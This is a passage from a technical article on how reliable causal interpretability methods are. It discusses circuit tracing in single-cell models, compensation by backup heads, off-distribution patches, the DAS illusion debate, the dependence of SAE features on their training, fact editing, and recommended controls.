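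In the March preprint, Kendiukhov reported that the direction was right for 56.4% of pairs and compared this with 50% for guessing. That baseline is too low when both the predicted and measured changes are mostly negative. If 85% of predicted changes and 55% of measured changes are negative, unrelated predictions will match the measurements 53.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45). The published version corrects for this and uses a larger set of pairs. It also separates out direct pairs, in which laboratory data show the first gene's protein binding to DNA at the second gene.

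| Gene pairs | Number | Correct direction | Expected without any knowledge | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562, all | 785,087 | 52.08% | 52.06% | 0.03 |
| K562, direct | 3,545 | 56.05% | 55.16% | 0.89 |
| RPE1, all | 816,410 | 56.40% | 56.05% | 0.35 |
| RPE1, direct | 5,009 | 60.27% | 59.24% | 1.03 |

The size of a link had almost no correlation with the size of the measured response. Kendiukhov sees a weak but detectable signal in the direct pairs. Their excess is about 30 times that of indirect pairs in K562 and three times in RPE1, but these ratios make the result look stronger than it is. With 3,545 pairs, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points even if the pairs are independent, so an excess of 0.89 points could easily be chance. The RPE1 excess of 1.03 points is about one and a half standard errors.

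The effect is larger in the binding data. The pairs of transcription factor and target that the links predicted had binding evidence about twice as often as possible pairs in general. But active genes tend to have many transcription factors bound to them, and the genes that activate a feature most strongly are probably active. A comparison with equally active genes would guard against the problem that made attention look informative in RPE1.

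Circuit tracing therefore gives good evidence about how Geneformer's features depend on each other, but very little about how genes do. The gap may not be due entirely to the model. One link between features can produce 225 gene pairs, all with the same predicted direction, and few of them are likely to be real regulatory relationships. Removing a feature shared by many genes is also a different intervention from silencing one gene.

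### Other evidence and the lack of replication

Some evidence suggests that these models hold regulatory information in another form. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models*, measured how close the vectors for pairs of genes lie in the residual stream. In kidney cells, adding these measurements from all of scGPT's layers raised the AUC for recognising TRRUST links from 0.505 to 0.627. The gains in immune and lung cells were between 0.027 and 0.042. The gains remained when the test pairs contained either new transcription factors or new targets, but when both were new, the gain was at most 0.003. The vectors may help rank candidate links for genes with some known partners, but there is little sign of a general rule that applies to pairs in which both genes are new.

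According to Kendiukhov, Geneformer's developers had earlier deleted genes from the model's input and found that deleting a transcription factor affected its direct targets more than the wider set of genes that respond to its loss. This is useful evidence from a different group, and deleting genes tests the model's response to a missing gene more directly than examining attention weights does. The evidence would be more convincing with controls for variance and average activity.

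Almost all the other evidence comes from one author, whose studies share models and K562 data. The atlas and the circuit tracing also use the same SAEs. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) extends the tracing to every active feature at one layer, but it builds on the same line of work. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) looks for circuits using transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate an MLP's computation. It does not repeat the knockdown tests.

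As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated those tests or published a reply to them. Peer reviewers of the circuit-tracing paper asked whether its links merely restated correlations between genes, and Kendiukhov found that such correlations explained less than 1% of the variation in link strength. One reviewer pointed out that knockdown screens mix direct and indirect targets, which led to the separate analysis of direct pairs. Kendiukhov has released the code, so another group could start by repeating the head removals and measuring the model's own predictions instead of its attention weights.

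## What causal claims these analyses can support

When Kendiukhov removed 50 of Geneformer's attention heads, the score barely changed, which could have several explanations. The same is true of most intervention results, and evidence that is strong enough for one claim about a model may be too weak for another. The table lists six claims in rough order of strength, using an invented medical model that warns a doctor when a patient is allergic to a drug.

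| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information is readable | The activations contain the allergy | A probe or feature that detects it in new cases better than a word count or an untrained copy of the model does |
| A component affects the output on these inputs | Changing head A changes the logit of the warning | A larger effect than the same edit has on comparable components |
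| The component is necessary | Without head A, the warning disappears | Removal, preferably by inserting values from similar inputs |
| The component is sufficient | Restoring head A brings the warning back | Restoration in a corrupted run, with a separate check on each answer's logit |
| A circuit carries out a stated algorithm | The circuit finds the allergy, finds the drug and compares them | Edits to each intermediate step that change the answer only when the algorithm predicts a change |
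| The account holds on new inputs | The same circuit handles notes from other hospitals | The same tests on inputs unlike those that led to the account |

The order is rough because neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. All six claims are about the model, not about whether its answers are right.

### When one head is enough and when both are needed

We can use the allergy model to work through the two cases from the lending example with numbers. In one, heads A and B both carry the allergy to the end of the prompt, and a later MLP adds 2 to the logit of "Warning" if it receives the allergy from either head. In the other, A carries the allergy, B carries the name of the drug, and the MLP adds 2 only if it receives both. The table shows how the logit changes when a researcher removes heads from a clean run, or restores them in a corrupted run with no allergy and a different drug.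 Removing or restoring B alone gives the same results as doing so with A alone.

| | Remove A | Remove both | Restore A | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Both heads are needed | −2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Head A is sufficient but not necessary if the MLP needs only one of the two heads, and necessary but not sufficient if it needs both. The heads' separate effects also don't sum to their joint effect. When the MLP needs both, removing either head alone causes a drop of 2, and removing both also causes a drop of 2 rather than 4.

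The answer also depends on the prompts. If the corrupted prompt drops the allergy but keeps the drug, head B already has the right value, and restoring A alone brings the warning back. A is now sufficient, although the model has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the components found by restoration as a cross-section of the circuit, meaning enough of it to carry the information that differs between the two prompts.

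Testing heads together would settle many of these cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly. ESM-3 has 1,152 heads, which make 662,976 pairs.

### Models that compensate for damage

Real models often behave as if either head were enough. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a general language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual statements. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit might appear to add only 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and which researchers had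 suspected as the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads and found that models from several families compensated for the loss on ordinary text (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). The compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a helpful head sometimes even improved the prediction. They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to the final normalisation. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to an answer's logit of 15, and removing it reduces the norm of the residual stream enough that the normalisation scales up everything left by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

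Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small's name task. Removing the three main name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing eight known backups along with them did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. Their method removes the main heads first, then ranks every other head by how much its own removal effect has grown. The ranking separated the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they first removed three different heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The method avoids testing every pair, but a researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

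"Backup" may be the wrong word for some of these components. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four general models whether statements were true. They moved one or two key neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). The contributions of most later components followed a straight line:

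contribution to the right answer = own + γλ

With own = 0 and γ = −1, a component contributes −1 in the intact model, 0 when the key neuron is set to its neutral value and +1 when it is set to the opposite value. A researcher who compares only the first and last cases might conclude that the component started compensating for the change, when it had been counteracting the key neuron all along. Of the 81 later components that the key neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those counteracted the key neurons. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words about truth and tested only one kind of question in these models, so backup components that stay inactive until the key neurons are changed may well exist elsewhere.

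Under either explanation, an unchanged output is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. Gong and colleagues' method would directly test the redundancy that Kendiukhov suspected in Geneformer, if the outcome depended on layers after the removed heads.

### Activations that no input produces

A patch combines values from two runs, and the combination may be one that no real input would produce. Suppose the natural activations for some class all lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, (0, 0), and include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, used this construction to prove that patching individual numbers will eventually leave the natural range for almost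 any shape of distribution. They also measured such departures for three common methods: adding an average difference, substituting an SAE's reconstruction and patching a learned subspace.

Grant and colleagues argue that a patch can be harmless even when it moves an activation away from the values it takes on real inputs, because later layers may ignore the directions in which it moved. The patch is a problem if it triggers a computation that never runs on real inputs, and how much this matters depends on the claim. A very large push, like the one in the mortgage study, can show what later layers are able to do but not what they do on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures in a 7-billion-parameter model, without losing accuracy, by adding a penalty when they trained the patch. They present this as a first step, since it reduces all departures without identifying the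 harmful ones.

### Directions that wake an unused pathway

The risk is greatest when researchers train the patch itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction, or a few of them, such that patching along it produces the answer the researcher wants. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden numbers:

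hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so the signal travels through h₃. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5. This second patch changes the output because the difference in h₁ between the runs makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

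Makelov and colleagues then trained a direction in a GPT-2 Small MLP that seems to play little part in the name task. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the MLP's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%, which they took as a sign of the same illusion.

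Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that h₃, the genuine pathway, fails the same test. Part of the h₃ direction also lies in the space that the output weights ignore, and without that part the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They added that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Both objections are fair, but neither explains why part of an MLP should have a larger effect than the whole.

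Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer an explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They proved that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, the halfway direction contributes +4, the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane contributes −4, and h₃ contributes +4, for the correct total of 4. By the same reasoning, the rest of GPT-2's MLP must have had an opposite effect of roughly 55 percentage points. An objective that rewards larger effects will tend to select a part like this and omit the part that opposes it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the network's own activations, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a learned effect larger than that of the whole activation is not stronger evidence.

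In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in existing language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a task about gender, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on pathways of one planted type. This shows that DAS will find such pathways if they exist, but because these were planted, it doesn't show how common natural ones are. The steering directions in the triage and mortgage studies were differences between averages, so no training objective inflated their effects.

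### Several algorithms for one network

Even when a patch stays within the natural range, its result may fit more than one explanation. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues showed that several circuits or algorithms can fit the same data. Suppose a model flags a patient when exactly one of two records lists an allergy. It might check that at least one record lists it and that they don't both do so, or it might compare the records and flag a difference. Both methods give the same answer for every patient. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look for an internal signal meaning "both records list it" and see whether changing that signal changes the answer. Similarly, more than one formula fitted the weights of Konda's elliptic-curve neuron.

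The causal abstraction framework makes such tests precise. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small set of variables, assigns each variable to part of the network, and swaps that part between runs. The network's answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The allergy model might have two variables, "allergic to penicillin" and "the drug is a penicillin". One patient is allergic and takes aspirin, and another is not allergic and takes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Neither needs a warning. But if the researcher copies the drug variable from the second run into the first, the algorithm predicts a warning. The test is demanding because neither original run produces the predicted answer.

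The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. Wu and colleagues say that a score of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful description of the network under the swaps tested, and that they have reached about 85% for a language model solving a simple reasoning task. A single average can mislead. If 90% of the swaps should produce no warning, a model that never produces one scores 90%, so researchers should report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer.

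The framework also needs limits on how variables map to the network. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear mapping can align any algorithm with a network. The mapping can then do the computation itself, much as a powerful probe can learn a task from activations that merely contain the inputs. Many researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, but according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues found that even these sometimes score above the network's own accuracy. Testing the mapping on new inputs and on an untrained network would help reveal whether it is doing the computation itself. Allowing only linear mappings could also lead researchers to reject a correct algorithm whose variables the model stores nonlinearly.

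Having several valid descriptions of a network need not be a defect. Wu and colleagues compare the three-number network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the network's hidden layer would exchange the "genuine" and "illusory" directions. But they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, which makes the unused pathway a less natural description.

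An account can also be right for one set of prompts and wrong as a general description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work on the name task had called a "previous-token head". On 150 passages from a broad text collection, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is still a strong tendency, and the label may suit the name task, but it overstates what the head does elsewhere. Similarly, a circuit found with medical exam questions could fail to describe how the model processes hospital notes.

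### Features that depend on the SAE

With SAEs, the features themselves also depend on how the SAE was trained. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that features differ between training runs, and Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs can find features that score well even in untrained models. Removing a feature can still have a real effect when there are other ways to divide up the activation, but this shows that the model responds to that direction, not that it uses the feature as a unit.

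Cho, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of removing features in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026). They studied features tied to a single word or word fragment because the expected effect is easy to state. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active and measured the change in its token's logit. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed random features of similar strength.

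| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Layers where removal disturbed a later layer | Features whose token kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
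| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average fall also grew with depth, from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last. Removing early features disturbed later layers more.

A lower logit is weaker evidence that a feature is necessary than damage to a behaviour would be, though Cho and colleagues call these features necessary. A fall of 0.262 in the logit would lower a probability of 50% to about 43%. When a feature is active on its own token, the next token is also rarely the same one. Cho and colleagues chose features whose directions resemble the token's own vector, which could explain part of the effect. The effect remained significant in eight of nine tests when they compared these features with others that had a similar resemblance.

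The comparison between families is harder to interpret. The table's last column applies a logit lens at the edited layer, before later components can respond, so a high figure means that the edit barely moved the token, not that Hydra-style compensation occurred. The removal tests never used LlamaScope on the same model as either of the other families, so its difference from them could come from the models, although the abstract describes the contrast as "on the same base model". On the two models that BatchTopK and GemmaScope shared, removing BatchTopK features disturbed later layers more for the same tokens. This is better evidence that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE's training.

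Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a closer control, pairing each feature with another of matched size that was active in the same layer and at the same position. Removing features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of tokens changed the top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the paired features. These effects are probably much larger than Cho and colleagues' averages because Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt where it was most active.

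### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that editing a fact can work even in a layer where patching doesn't locate it. A hospital that wants to correct one outdated fact in a medical model, such as a dose limit, may therefore not need to edit the weights where patching locates that fact.

The edit in question adds a small correction to one MLP matrix W:

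new output = Wk + u(v·k)

Here k is the MLP's internal activation, v is a direction that picks out the subject (say, the drug) and u is a direction that leads to the new answer. If v·k is 1 for that drug and near 0 for others, the edit adds u only when the drug appears. The edit works only if the layer has a signal that distinguishes the drug and later layers respond to u. Both conditions can hold even if the layer never stored the original fact.

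Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This explains how an edit can work somewhere other than where the fact is stored, although it doesn't prove that every successful edit works this way. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues also cite findings that changing one fact often fails to update others that logically follow from it. For example, a new dose limit might appear in answers to direct questions but have no effect on a prescription the model writes.

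Sun and colleagues' weight patching is a more direct guide because it tests whether moving particular weights transfers a behaviour. When changing a single fact, it is safest to try the edit in several layers, including some that patching did not pick out, and compare the results on rephrased questions, related facts and unrelated patients.

### Controls for specialised models

The controls a study needs depend on its claim, but these would settle most of the ambiguities:

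- For a probe or labelled feature, report the score of a classifier that counts words or short sequences, and of the same method on an untrained copy of the model. An SAE study should add a partly random SAE.
- Test the general parent model, if there is one.
- Choose clean and corrupted prompts that change one fact at a time, which the fair-lending prompts did not.
- Patch in both directions and report raw logits as well as fractions.
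- Compare the chosen components with several random sets from the same layers, and match the size of the edits.
- Report how far each edit moved the activations relative to their natural variation, and confirm that the outcome depends on something after the edit.
- If removal has no effect, remove suspected backups too. Planting a known mechanism and recovering it would show that the method can detect one.
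- Compare any learned direction with a patch of the whole activation.
- Repeat SAE results with a second SAE trained from a different random start.
- Test the final account on inputs from another source, and count the correct answers that an edit spoils as well as the errors it fixes.

Most of these take little computation. The main exception is a second SAE, which can take as much as the first. A team without the compute to train one can still publish the effect of editing a feature, as long as it limits the claim to that direction and doesn't call the feature one of the model's own units.
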